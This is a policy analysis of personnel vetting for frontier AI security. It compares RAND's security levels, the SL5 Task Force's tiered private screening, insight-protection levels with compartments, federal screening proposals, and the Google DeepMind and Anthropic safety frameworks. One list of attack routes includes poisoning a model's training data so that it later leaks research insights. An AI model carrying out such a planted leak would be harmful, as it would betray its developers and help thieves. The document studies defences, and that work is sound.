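RAND chose this middle position to avoid two problems. Many general security frameworks let each organisation set its own requirements, which RAND thought could leave companies with very different ideas of what it takes to stop the same attacker. With a fixed checklist, a company may neglect its own particular weaknesses. RAND therefore suggests using a benchmark to see whether a company *consistently* falls short of what experts expect. Reaching the same goal by a slightly different route is not a concern.

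This leaves companies a lot of room on personnel measures. A company without six-monthly screening can still meet SL3 if something else protects it equally well against insiders, but RAND offers no way to judge whether it does, and no inspector decides. Even where RAND cites formal government standards for contractors, it says it means their security measures, not the process of proving compliance.

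*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that one developer's safety framework aligns its security levels with RAND's goals and principles "rather than the benchmarks". Under that wording, a company could claim a level while adopting few of its staff measures. In their work on research ideas, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also avoid presenting their levels as compliance requirements, calling them "conditional rather than prescriptive".

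RAND was most cautious about SL5, which it judged out of reach in 2024. It said that off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. RAND left out measures that would need novel research or whose feasibility was unknown, so it expected companies to be able to develop those that did not yet exist. It thought that developing and deploying the critical ones might take about five years, and doubted that this would happen unless someone actively asked for it.

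The parts of SL5 still missing in 2024 were mainly technical. The specialised hardware for holding weights did not exist, and no one had worked out how to run a commercial service under SL5's restrictions. Most of the staff measures were ordinary by comparison. A company could have hired guards and required people to work in pairs, although this would have been costly and unpopular.

Counterintelligence support is the exception, because a company can't easily supply it alone. RAND expected that meeting all of SL5 would probably require help from the national security community. Its appendix gives examples of this help, including advice on secure rooms and tamper-resistant enclosures, recommended software, a short list of trusted hardware suppliers, and counterintelligence support. RAND doesn't list government investigations of employees.

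In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, RAND's lead author, later proposed a national program to reach SL5 that would address personnel security as well as hardware, software and facilities. Nevo therefore regards personnel security at SL5 as unfinished too, even though the 2024 benchmark added no new checks on people at that level.

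## How does the SL5 Standard imitate a government clearance?

RAND's framework leaves open how a company at SL5 should vet its staff. In 2026 the SL5 Task Force proposed an answer, copying the structure of the US clearance system and looking for a private substitute for each part that only the government can supply. Under the proposal, the company rates every job by its sensitivity, collects a long disclosure form from the person who will do it, makes a decision about trusting that person that binds nobody outside the company, and keeps checking afterwards.

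### The task force and its draft

The SL5 Task Force started in March 2025 as a project of a US non-profit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of about 50 people from AI companies, national security, data centres and chip makers, with a separate working group for personnel security. In *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) count 100 people on the technical side alone, including government security specialists and security engineers from frontier AI companies, which they do not name.

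The task force does not expect any company to operate at SL5 today. It wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach that level within six months of deciding to. Its first draft therefore covers only what takes years to prepare, such as secure buildings, specialised chips and a vetted workforce.

Vetting belongs on that list because it can be slow. The US government had a backlog of more than 725,000 investigations in June 2018, which delayed hiring, according to Intelligence Community News' *Closing Insider Threat Gaps*. An AI company would have far fewer people to check, but it would have to build its vetting team from nothing. If it started only after deciding to activate SL5, vetting could take up much of the six months.

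Version 0.1 of the draft is dated March 2026. The task force posted it as a preprint in May and revised the web version on 4 June. Its first author, Lisa Thiergart, now runs an organisation called Security Level 5, which is prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with AI companies, according to *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile by the research training program MATS. She therefore has a professional stake in companies adopting the standard.

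The task force wrote the draft as an "overlay" on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Each control is a general requirement, often with a blank for the organisation to fill. The control on personnel screening, for example, requires an organisation to screen people before giving them access and to rescreen them as often as it decides. The task force sets the rescreening frequency and adds guidance on what the screening should include.

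*SL5 Standard for AI Security* uses a format that lets a company already following the NIST catalogue see what SL5 would add. It has 43 controls, seven of which deal mainly with trust in people. Three come under personnel security, and the other four cover the insider threat program, two-person approval, visitor escorts, and screening of outside developers. The task force considers many more controls necessary for SL5, including most of those in existing high-security baselines, and plans to map them in later versions.

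The standard refers companies to a separate document, the Sensitivity Levels Framework of November 2025, for the exact definition of each tier, the criteria for accepting or rejecting a person, and the conditions for letting someone start work before vetting ends. A company therefore could not set up the vetting from the standard alone.

### How a position gets its tier

The company assigns every position a Sensitivity Level, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on how much access the job gives to the models the standard protects and to the infrastructure that secures them. SenL-1 is for ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 is for custodians of the weights, whose access the company divides into compartments. The company reviews each level once a year, and sooner if the duties or access change significantly. Outside developers who work on critical hardware or components also get a level.

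Government agencies also start with the job. The US government's personnel office has them place national security positions at one of three sensitivity levels (OPM, 2017). Agencies rate positions by possible damage, while the task force rates them by access. People with more access can usually do more damage, but a company can look up access more easily because its own systems record who can reach what.

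Because the standard rates the job, seniority alone also doesn't determine a person's tier. A technician who maintains the machines that hold the weights could need a higher tier than a vice-president who never goes near them.

The table shows the scheme as the task force published it in May 2026. Each tier includes the obligations of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Vetting | Monitoring | Obligations the tier adds |
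|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Private SF-86 | Periodic criminal record checks; account audits | Standard non-disclosure agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Private SF-86 | Heavier than at SenL-2 | Reports of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Private SF-86; interviews with the person and references | Heavier than at SenL-3 | Notice of travel; acknowledgement of the dual authorisation rules |
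| SenL-5 | Private SF-86; interviews with the person and references | Intensive monitoring of how the person uses compartmented systems | Special protocols for custodians; restrictions after leaving |

### The Private SF-86 and the interviews

The main document at every tier is the task force's "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the government's long questionnaire. The company may check the answers only against sources that a private employer can lawfully use.

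The task force would give its form to everyone, including staff with only ordinary corporate access, which is more than the government asks at the lowest level. At the highest level, the company can't investigate people as thoroughly as the government can, because most federal records are closed to it.

Collecting the form from everyone also creates more files that a foreign recruiter would want to steal, even though most of the employees in them could not reach the weights.

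The company seems to check the answers more thoroughly at higher tiers. The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* describes "baseline checks" at SenL-1, rising to verified interviews at SenL-4 and SenL-5. A company could read this to mean that it collects the full form from junior office staff but verifies little of it.

Interviews with the person and their references assess character and reliability. The task force does not explain what makes an interview "verified". It could reasonably mean that the company confirms a reference is a real person who knew the applicant, which would help against someone with an invented career. Interviews are the part of a government investigation that a company can copy most closely, since talking to a former colleague requires no legal authority, but former colleagues may be less candid with a private company than with a federal investigator.

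After the interviews, someone must decide whether the employee passes, and the government keeps that decision separate from the investigation. Under the SL5 scheme, the company that wants the employee to start work also investigates them, decides whether they pass, and grants the access. The company could give the decision to a separate team, but it would still be judging people it has chosen to hire, sometimes after a long search.

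The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* asks whether private vetting is sufficient for SL5 at all. It also leaves open what would count as equivalent screening for people who are not US citizens or who work in offices abroad. The US government mostly avoids that problem by clearing only citizens, with rare exceptions. An AI company that employs researchers from many countries could not adopt the same rule without losing some of them.

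By mid-June 2026, the SL5 Task Force had rewritten the screening control in *Personnel Screening*, which no longer mentions the Private SF-86 or the interviews. The new text gives companies two ways to vet the people with the most sensitive access: a formal partnership with the government, or the Sensitivity Levels. It also describes vetting at the highest tiers as "an active area of research". The five tiers and the rescreening intervals remain, and the overview still includes the interviews. The Private SF-86 may now appear only in the separate framework document, so a company that follows the revised control alone would not know that it had to collect one.

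### Rescreening and monitoring

Under the SL5 Standard, a SenL-1 employee is rescreened every 18 months and a SenL-5 custodian every 13. The standard gives no figures for the tiers in between. Over ten years, the SenL-1 employee would be rescreened six times and the custodian nine, a small difference given how much more harm the custodian could do. Employees are also rescreened when they move to a job with a higher tier or when monitoring turns up a warning sign.

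These intervals are far shorter than the government's old cycle for clearance holders, but more than twice as long as the six months RAND sets for people with sensitive access, which applies from SL3 through SL5. A company that followed the task force's schedule to reach SL5 would therefore miss one of RAND's benchmarks for SL3. The gap may matter less than it seems, because RAND never defined its "extensive screening", and a light check twice a year might reveal less than a thorough one every 13 months. The task force does not explain why it chose different intervals.

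Between screenings, the company relies on monitoring through an insider threat program, which brings together information security, personnel security, physical security, lawyers and human resources. At the lowest two tiers, the company periodically repeats criminal record checks and audits accounts. At SenL-5, it closely monitors what custodians do on the systems they can access. If signs of risk appear, it can suspend the person's access while it investigates.

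Human resources staff are included because some insider crimes follow visible trouble at work, such as lasting discontent or conflict with colleagues, according to NIST, whose text the task force builds on. NIST calls the evidence for this compelling and suggests using those signs to decide whom to monitor more closely. It also warns that using personnel records this way could raise serious privacy concerns and advises companies to involve a legal team. State law can also limit monitoring, and the task force lists California and Illinois as places where it may not be feasible.

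The company's monitoring would tend to detect different things from the government's. The company has complete records of what its staff do on its own machines, but it mostly cannot obtain the outside data that the government's automated checks use. It could notice a researcher copying files at midnight, but probably not payments into the researcher's foreign bank account.

### Obligations by tier

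Each employee signs an access agreement, with stricter terms at higher tiers. From SenL-3, employees must report foreign contacts and accept limits on other paid work. From SenL-4, they must also notify the company when they travel. SenL-5 custodians accept special protocols and restrictions that continue after they leave. Employees sign again when their tier or the agreement changes, after each rescreening, or once a year.

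The government's equivalent is a reporting directive that covers everyone with access to any classified information and people in sensitive jobs without that access. The Defense Logistics Agency explained to its staff that everyone covered must report all unofficial foreign travel and foreign contacts. Contractors also need approval before they travel abroad, with a few exceptions such as unplanned day trips to Canada or Mexico, according to the National Law Review.

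The task force's travel rule is less strict. It starts only at the fourth of five tiers, and employees must notify the company of a trip but don't need its permission. The company can still brief them beforehand and ask questions afterwards.

The penalties for failing to report also differ. Under the directive from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, people can lose their eligibility for national security work, which threatens their careers because any job that requires a clearance becomes much harder to get. An AI company can take away access, dismiss the employee and perhaps sue, but the employee could immediately apply to a competitor.

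Reporting duties also depend on honesty. Linwei Ding did not tell Google about the job he was discussing in China or the company he founded there. A SenL-3 agreement would have required him to disclose both. If he had stayed silent anyway, the agreement would have given Google clear grounds to act, but only after Google found out some other way.

### Two people for every sensitive act

The task force adds two rules to vetting that should prevent a corrupt employee acting alone from stealing the weights.

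*Dual authorisation* requires two authorised people to approve certain commands before a system will carry them out. The company chooses which commands, with an emphasis on those that involve the protected models or the keys that encrypt them. For any operation on the weights, at least one of the two people must be a SenL-5 custodian. The company enforces the rule by technical means, such as splitting the knowledge of a cryptographic key between two people so that neither can use it alone.

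*Two-person integrity* requires two authorised people to be present at all times in the most protected rooms, which the task force calls Red Zones. This extends RAND's SL5 rule from the system that holds the weights to the whole room.

The task force says dual authorisation is particularly important because private vetting has limits against sophisticated attackers. The company assumes that its checks may have let an agent through, and arranges the work so that the agent would need an accomplice.

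The rules help more when fewer people hold the top tier. Suppose, using the invented figure from earlier, that each person with access has a 0.5 percent chance of helping a thief in a given year, and that these chances are independent. Among 20 custodians, there is about a 10 percent chance that at least one is corrupt, but less than a 0.5 percent chance that at least two are, so a rule that forces a thief to find a partner cuts the risk by a factor of about 20. With 500 custodians, the chance that at least two are corrupt rises to about 71 percent.

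Two corrupt custodians would still have to be on duty together, and NIST suggests rotating approval duties so that they cannot arrange to be. But assuming that custodians are corrupted independently probably makes the rules look better than they are. A state that has recruited one employee knows whom it needs next, and the first recruit can point out which colleagues are in debt or unhappy.

### From job offer to unescorted access

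For example, an AI company might hire a researcher to study how its most capable model works internally. This field, called mechanistic interpretability, involves examining the weights directly, so the task force requires the systems that do this work to sit inside a Weight Enclave, an isolated part of the company's protected network that holds the weights.

The company rates a job before it makes an offer. Suppose it rates a researcher's job SenL-5 because she will need to enter the most protected rooms on her own authority. She accepts the offer and fills in the Private SF-86. The company compares her answers with the records it can lawfully obtain, then interviews her and her references. Someone at the company weighs the results against the criteria in the framework document and decides whether she passes.

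If she passes, she signs agreements covering everything in the table, from non-disclosure to the restrictions that apply after she leaves. The standard does not specify how long those restrictions last or what they forbid.

The company may want a new hire to start before her vetting is finished. The task force allows provisional access during vetting if the company adds safeguards to make up for the missing checks. It leaves the list of safeguards to the framework. The government's interim clearance serves the same purpose.

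Until the researcher holds SenL-5, a colleague who does must stay with her whenever she is in a Red Zone, and the company must log everything she does there. She could therefore begin some work on her first day if the company could spare a custodian to accompany her. The same rules apply to visiting vendors.

The rooms are also modeled on the government's secure rooms for Sensitive Compartmented Information. The SL5 Task Force's *ICD 705 Facility Requirements*, named after the intelligence directive that governs those rooms, adapts the government's rules. It replaces classified information with protected models and secrets, the government official who certifies the room with the company's chief security officer or site security manager, and a security clearance with SenL-5. The task force questions whether a company that certifies its own rooms provides meaningful assurance.

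NIST lets an organisation choose what it requires of people who enter a facility unescorted. The options include security clearances, formal authorisations, a need for access, or a requirement the organisation defines itself. The task force selected "security clearances" and named SenL-5 as the clearance. The self-defined option would have been more accurate. A reader who skims the standard could think it asks for staff with government clearances.

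Once the researcher has SenL-5, she enters the room through a small space between two interlocking doors. She gives several proofs of identity, and sensors detect anyone following her in. She leaves her phone outside because the task force allows no wireless devices. The room has no windows unless safety rules require them, and at least one other authorised person is in it with her.

Passing every check does not exempt her from any of the limits on working with the weights. The company must test and digitally sign any code before it runs in a Weight Enclave, and the task force bans interactive coding there, which will frustrate a researcher used to trying something, looking at the result and trying again. Operations on the weights need a second person's approval, and hardware limits how much data can leave the enclave.

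The company screens her again after 13 months. If monitoring finds something worrying before then, the company can suspend her access at once and screen her early.

### A custodian tier that could cover most researchers

The task force describes SenL-5 as a tier for custodians of the weights, which suggests a small group, but its rules for buildings could make the group very large.

The protected network, which the task force calls the SL5 Network, has no outside connections. The company uses it to develop, train and internally deploy its most capable models. The Weight Enclaves are only one part of the network. In the rest, researchers can try out new code quickly and AI models can run experiments in confined environments, without direct access to the weights. Most research staff would presumably do most of their work there.

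The overview, however, puts all of the network's hardware inside a Red Zone, along with every place from which people can use the network, including remote offices such as one in San Francisco. Only SenL-5 holders may be in a Red Zone without an escort. A researcher who writes code on the protected network but never touches the weights would therefore need either the same SenL-5 status as the custodians or a SenL-5 escort whenever she worked there.

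If a company has 500 researchers on this network and gives SenL-5 to only 20 of them, each of those 20 would have to escort 24 colleagues every working day, on top of their own jobs. The task force sets no limit on how many people one escort may watch, but an escort watching 24 people write code is not supervising any of them closely. SenL-4 would also lose much of its purpose, because employees at that level have passed the interviews and accepted the travel rule but need the same constant escort as a visiting repair worker.

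The company could instead give all 500 researchers SenL-5. Escorts would no longer be a problem, but the company would have to interview 500 people and their references, repeat the screening every 13 months and monitor everyone intensively. All 500 would face restrictions after leaving. The two-person rules would also lose much of their value, as in the earlier calculation with 500 custodians.

The task force has reasons for the strict rule. It adopted the government's building standards for secure rooms, along with the principle that only cleared people work inside them unescorted. Its definition of protected information also covers secrets, not just models. Many of a company's research ideas would be in the wider network, where limits on copying do little to protect them. If the task force wants to protect those ideas from the most capable states, it would need to vet most researchers strictly.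 SenL-5 would then be a tier for the whole research staff, and the label "custodian" would no longer fit.

The June revision only partly narrows the group that needs top-tier vetting. Its rewritten screening control requires vetting "in proportion" to access for people with unescorted access to Weight Enclaves, and does not mention Red Zones. A company that followed this control could reserve the top tier, SenL-5, for the few people who enter the enclaves. But in June the overview still required SenL-5 for unescorted access to any Red Zone and still put every access point inside one, so a company that followed the overview could not limit SenL-5 to that group.

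The narrower reading fits the rest of the design better. The task force separated the enclaves from the wider network so that it could apply its strictest controls to the weights and let research move faster elsewhere. Staff can also use the models from outside an enclave through an interface, so few of them should need to enter one. The June text on buildings lets the required construction rules vary with the threat. A company that worries mainly about stolen weights and keys may apply a different subset of those rules from one that also fears sabotage or the theft of research ideas. The task force could make the change by tying the vetting tiers to the same choice.

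It would then need to define "unescorted access" to an enclave. If the phrase covers only people who walk into the room, the 20 custodians in the example might be enough. If it also covers people who send code into the enclave from elsewhere, the number could rise back towards 500.

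## What do other proposals ask for, and where do they differ?

The SL5 Standard would require strict vetting of most of a company's researchers only if the company wanted to protect its research ideas as well as its weights. The framework by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, which RAND published in July 2026, starts with protecting research ideas. At its highest level it asks for cleared staff, which RAND's 2024 framework did not. Nevo's plan for a federal programme and the agenda by Gekker and colleagues also cover vetting. These proposals differ on whom to vet, who should do the vetting and what should trigger it.

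The same people worked on several of these proposals. Nevo led the 2024 RAND study, wrote the federal plan and co-authored both 2026 papers. Brass-Gershovich and Steratore also worked on both 2026 papers. Agreement among the proposals is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate teams would be.

### Stealing ideas instead of weights

The RAND team defines an algorithmic insight as a technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems, for example by making them more capable or cheaper to run. The definition excludes weights, raw data and anything already public.

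Insights are valuable because they reduce the computing power a developer needs. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for language models to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one model to use immediately, whereas a stolen insight gives them nothing to run but can be applied to every model they train afterwards, if they have the computers, data and engineers.

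The team's five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) use the same attacker classes as the weight levels. Each includes the protections of the weight level with the same number and adds more. A company can choose different levels for the two, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights, if it thinks attackers are more likely to want the weights.

The team consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. Three specialised in human intelligence attacks, and only one in AI research. The resulting list has 44 methods of attack in the same nine categories as before. The team counts six as new:

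- learning from former employees
- drawing insights out of staff in conversation
- watching or listening from outside a building
- planting cameras or microphones inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that it later leaks insights

The list of human routes now also includes seduction, and it no longer includes executives who knowingly let an outsider in.

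Workshop participants consistently treated human intelligence as the most important threat. They also thought that even amateurs could exploit former employees and exposed passwords, or use social engineering. The study refers to an appendix for its full feasibility scores, but that appendix describes compartmentalisation and contains none. Readers therefore can't compare the human routes with one another, as they can the routes to weights.

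### Why know-how makes trust more important

Many of the best protections for weights work because weights are large. The 1 GB monthly output limit in RAND's 2024 example would make copying the weights take years. An idea that fits in a few lines of pseudocode might take up 1 KB, so the same limit would allow a million of them out every month. A researcher can also pass on an idea without using a computer. Workshop participants said some of the most important ideas in AI could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

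A company can close an employee's account on their last day, but it cannot take back what they know about the training process, and they may not realise that some of this is a trade secret. It also cannot easily restrict an idea to 20 people, because engineers often have to understand a technique to apply it. With fewer technical limits available, the company has to rely more on vetting.

However, vetting does little against some of the routes the team added. In elicitation, someone starts a friendly technical conversation and steers it towards what they want to know. The target may be loyal and simply enjoy talking about their work, as many researchers do at conferences. Training and rules about what staff may discuss would help more than a background check. A check at hiring also does little to predict what a person will do for a competitor several years later.

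The team's example of a former employee is weak evidence that people leak secrets from memory. The team cites a 2025 US indictment of an engineer who uploaded technical files and left to start a company. These details match the Ding case. That engineer copied files, which leaves traces a company can detect. A stronger reason to vet people with valuable know-how is the risk that some intend to pass it on, including agents a state has placed in the company.

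### Compartments limit what one person can give away

The team mainly recommends compartmentalisation, dividing information so that each person sees only what their job requires. Its example is a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data. Another team has a recipe for training models with much less computing power, and Dr. Chen needs to know how well it works with different data.

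Without compartments, if an employee needs information about another team's recipe, a colleague could paste the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL2, the other team's leader gives her only a summary of what she needs, which depends on managers using good judgement.

At ISL3, each compartment has a codeword, a list of authorised people and its own non-disclosure agreement. When someone requests information from another compartment, a member of that team writes a summary that leaves out the techniques. A monitoring system records the transfer and raises an alert if it is the first between those two compartments. At ISL4, two people must approve the request, the compartments use separate encryption keys, and the recipient's copy carries a hidden marker that would identify the recipient as the source of a leak.

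At ISL5, Dr. Chen does not know who works in the other compartment. Two people there prepare the summary, a security officer reviews it, and Dr. Chen receives it on a controlled storage device under a two-person rule.

The Dr. Chen example is an easy one because she can do her job with a summary. The team acknowledges that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, and that it is particularly difficult to keep each of them in one compartment.

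Compartments reduce the size of a loss more than the chance of one. Suppose a company has 500 researchers, each with a 0.5 percent chance per year of helping a thief (the invented figure used earlier). If everyone knows everything, the thief has about a 92 percent chance of getting all the company's insights in a year. If the company splits the researchers into ten separate compartments of 50, the chance that at least one compartment leaks is still 92 percent. But each has only a 22 percent chance of leaking, so the thief gets about a fifth of the insights on average.

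Governments already compartmentalise secret work. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, few people in the most secure classified facilities have access to more than one working area. A national project to build advanced AI would probably need tighter security than most of these facilities have, according to the article.

The team considers planted agents hard to detect, so at ISL4 it uses compartments to try to ensure that a successful one learns about only one area. At ISL5 it adds cleared staff as a more direct defence, which it still calls imperfect.

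### Staff measures at the insight levels

The table shows what each level adds to the weight protections and to the levels below it.

| Level | Compartments | Measures for staff |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | None | None in the team's overview |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive research only with people who need it | Security training; formal exit procedures; protection for whistleblowers |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codewords, access lists and separate agreements | Screening of new hires in relevant roles; random checks of desks and devices; software that flags unusual behaviour |
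| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys; at least two people for the most sensitive insights | Surveillance for insider risk; disclosure of relationships; approval for foreign travel; review of publications; compulsory holidays and job rotation; searches on leaving secure areas |
| ISL5 | Separate facilities; no one works in two of the most sensitive compartments | Clearance or equivalent verification; no remote work on insights; tighter travel limits; possibly living on site |

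At ISL3, the roles to screen include security staff and people whose research involves many insights. The company can use commercial or government screening services. ISL3 also includes the measures in RAND's 2024 SL3, which require a check on all employees, so a company would have to check everyone even though ISL3's own rule sounds narrower. RAND doesn't define what this check involves either.

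ISL4 adds much more monitoring of current staff but no deeper investigation of their past. The company combines records of building entry, travel to high-risk places, unusual meetings, and the content of communications, and a security team follows up on anything that looks abnormal. People with access to the most sensitive insights must also disclose relationships that could create a conflict of interest or expose them to coercion. Compulsory holidays help because a colleague covering the work may notice something the usual person was hiding.

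The travel rule is stricter than the SL5 Standard's, which requires only notice. At ISL4, staff with access to insights need approval before they travel, especially to high-risk destinations. At ISL5, the company can forbid some trips.

The clearance requirement appears only at ISL5, although the study's summary lists "government-standard personnel vetting" among measures for "ISL4 or ISL5", which could lead a reader to expect it at ISL4. ISL5 also restricts access to specific insights to people cleared by one country, such as cleared US persons, and does not allow routine sharing with foreign-national staff. The SL5 Standard has no such rule.

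A private company cannot obtain clearances simply because its ideas are valuable. The ISL5 entry allows for "an equivalent verification process" and says that the company may need to coordinate with the government. It doesn't explain what would count as equivalent, so a company could argue that a private scheme like the Sensitivity Levels is enough. But the rest of the entry describes a national clearance system, so a strict reader would disagree.

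The experts overwhelmingly agreed that insiders and human intelligence operations are among the main risks. They disagreed mostly about whether the strictest measures are worth the damage to productivity and company culture. The team leaves that judgement to each company.

### Nevo's federal screening programme

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, Nevo proposes that the government design the screening. He argues that companies will not invest enough in security by themselves, because a stolen or sabotaged model would harm the country more than its developer, and a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that do not.

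Nevo assigns the personnel work to federal agencies:

- CISA, working with DCSA, would develop screening for people with access to sensitive AI systems, and would try not to slow hiring too much.
- CISA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would give companies guidelines and technical help on controlling access to weights and insights.
- The government would set up clear ways for staff to contact agencies about threats or suspicious activity. People who could undermine an important system on their own might later need special protection.

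He expects that the screening may require changes to the law, including exceptions to employment law. He cites as a precedent the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian nuclear power. He doesn't say whether CISA, DCSA or the companies would carry out the checks, or who would decide whether a person passed.

Nevo also wants the government to issue clearances to key industry staff more quickly, so that companies can receive classified intelligence about threats. Because staff would not need these clearances to work with the weights, they would probably go to a small number of executives and security staff.

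His plan has no separate budget or deadline for personnel. For the whole programme, he envisages two to three years of coordinated effort across government, led by the White House. His figure of "tens of billions" is for building highly secure data centres. Screening would cost far less, but the plan gives no basis for estimating the amount.

### Clearances, or checks without one

Gekker and colleagues offer two ways to involve the government. One is to extend the clearance process to AI researchers in sensitive roles. The other is to run selected parts of a clearance investigation, such as checks for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance. The second option fits AI companies better because most of what they need to protect is unclassified, but government investigators would need new legal authority to do this for purely private work.

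They would vet employees and contractors who handle sensitive weights, training data, company code, new algorithmic techniques or research that affects national security. At a frontier AI company, that could include most technical staff. They also want several levels of clearance, each with different access, but they do not specify the levels as the SL5 Task Force does.

A full government investigation covers finances, foreign ties, drug and alcohol use, mental health treatment and social media, and in some cases a false statement can bring legal penalties. Gekker and colleagues accept that not every part would suit unclassified work. They warn that excessive restrictions could slow research and make companies less attractive to talented staff.

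One of their proposed projects would help AI companies obtain facility clearances for classified work. Another would develop clearance-like systems inside companies for all other work. A third would expand the role of the government's AI Security Center so that companies learn how foreign states target their staff. They also point to a proposal in the 2026 US defence policy bill on security requirements for companies that supply AI to the Defense Department. Those requirements would apply only through a contract, so a company without one could ignore them.

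These details have less expert backing than the agenda's title might suggest. Fourteen workshop participants scored the priorities, and seven other experts judged how difficult each would be. Vetting ranked tenth on a cost-effectiveness score that combines importance, effort and how much others are already doing. Individual authors then wrote the detailed recommendations, using their own knowledge as well as the discussions. The ranking therefore supports working on vetting, but not any particular way of doing it.

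### When should stricter vetting begin?

None of these proposals specifies an AI capability that would make stricter vetting compulsory. In RAND's two frameworks, the company decides what to protect and from whom. Under the SL5 Standard, it decides whether to operate at SL5. Nevo wants the government to develop the tools now and decide later whether to require them, encourage them or leave them voluntary. Gekker and colleagues would tie vetting to a person's access to sensitive material and repeat it periodically, or when that access changes significantly. They leave the government to set the criteria for which companies must comply.

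In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI companies should not wait to strengthen their security. He thought they were comparing it with that of "random tech startups" rather than major defence projects, which he considered the right standard. He accepted that the theft of GPT-4's weights might not matter much, but was concerned that companies were already developing the algorithmic secrets behind much more capable future systems.

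There is good reason to set separate triggers for weights and ideas. A company can wait to tighten access to its weights until it has a model that a state would go to great lengths to steal, provided it has prepared in advance. It can't do the same with an idea that hundreds of employees already know. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some insights give an advantage for only a few weeks, while others could remain valuable for years. Vetting every researcher to protect the short-lived insights would make little sense.

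Preparation is also slow. Gekker and colleagues estimate that companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private investment. They estimate that SL5 would take at least five years and require active government support. These estimates cover security as a whole, with no separate figure for personnel measures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may need ISL3 or higher within several years to start building screening and monitoring programmes early, even if they are unsure which level they will need.

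| Proposal | Whom to vet | Who does the vetting | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's 2024 framework | All employees from SL3, with repeat screening for people with sensitive access | Not specified | The company's choice to defend against insiders or stronger attackers |
| SL5 Standard | All staff, in five tiers based on access | The company; since June 2026, a government partnership is another option for the most sensitive access | The company's decision to operate at SL5; then rescreening every 13 to 18 months |
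| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | New hires in relevant roles at ISL3, in addition to the SL3 checks; people with access to specific insights at ISL5 | Commercial or government services at ISL3; a national clearance system or an equivalent at ISL5 | The company's judgement of an insight's value and the likely attacker |
| Nevo | People with access to sensitive AI systems | CISA and DCSA design the screening; the plan does not say who runs it | Access to those systems; the government decides later whether to make it compulsory |
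| Gekker and colleagues | Employees and contractors who handle weights, training data, code, new techniques or research that affects national security | The government, through clearances or tailored checks, and companies through internal systems | Access to sensitive material; repeated periodically and after significant changes in access |

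## Have AI companies accepted these thresholds?

The proposals let a company, or later a government, decide when stricter vetting should begin. Several AI developers have published their own answers in frontier safety policies, which are voluntary documents that name dangerous abilities a model might gain and the protections the developer would then apply. METR, the research group that introduced the idea in 2023, counted in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* twelve developers with such a policy.

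Google DeepMind and Anthropic both refer to RAND's security levels in their own thresholds. Neither company recommends SL5 for any capability, and neither promises SL4 regardless of what competitors do. Engineers from frontier AI companies helped draft the SL5 Standard, but that does not commit their employers to it.

### The levels Google DeepMind recommends

Google DeepMind first attached security levels to capabilities in February 2025. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) gives a minimum security level for each of five "critical capability levels", the points at which a model without extra safeguards could contribute to severe harm.

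| What the model can do | Recommended level | Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2+ | The people it would help most are unlikely to be capable thieves |
| Help enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add severe harm | SL2+ | States might want the model, but defenders can adapt, so stronger security probably isn't worth its cost to innovation |
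| Systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | SL2+ | Harm would come more slowly, and society could respond |
| Speed up AI progress well beyond historical rates | SL3 | A thief could use it to build stronger models, but the weights are only part of what produces the speed-up |
| Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | SL4, if the whole field adopts it | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach far greater capabilities |

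Google created SL2+ by adding measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals to RAND's SL2, which does not cover insiders. Google's examples of these measures include a dedicated insider risk team, along with background checks and identity verification for staff with sensitive access. Earlier versions of Google's framework recommended SL2 for misuse, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a staff member at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Google's security goal for these three thresholds therefore did not include insiders until April 2026.

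Google adopts RAND's goals but not its benchmarks. It now suggests background checks at a lower level than RAND did, but for fewer people, since RAND's SL3 covers all employees. It says only that SL2+ "may include" such measures, and its staff measures do not increase after that level. Its examples for SL3 are controls that prevent anyone from acting alone and stop data from leaving, and for SL4 it mentions isolating the weights and strengthening data centres. A company could follow this description of SL4 without adopting anything like the nuclear-style reliability programme that RAND suggests at that level.

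Google DeepMind also allows itself to go ahead without the recommended security level if it judges its protections adequate, for example because they match what other developers apply to similar models. If every developer compared itself with the others in this way, they could all stay at the same low level. The GovAI commentator welcomes the higher standard but criticises Google for relying on internal judgement and for not saying who can block a deployment.

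Google treats employees who misuse a model without stealing it as a separate problem. It considers its ordinary controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, sufficient for now at the three SL2+ thresholds.

### The insiders Anthropic left out

Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 belongs to a separate scale from RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) said ASL-3 security should stop attackers including criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies, internal employees and state programmes, but only those state programmes using broad, untargeted methods.

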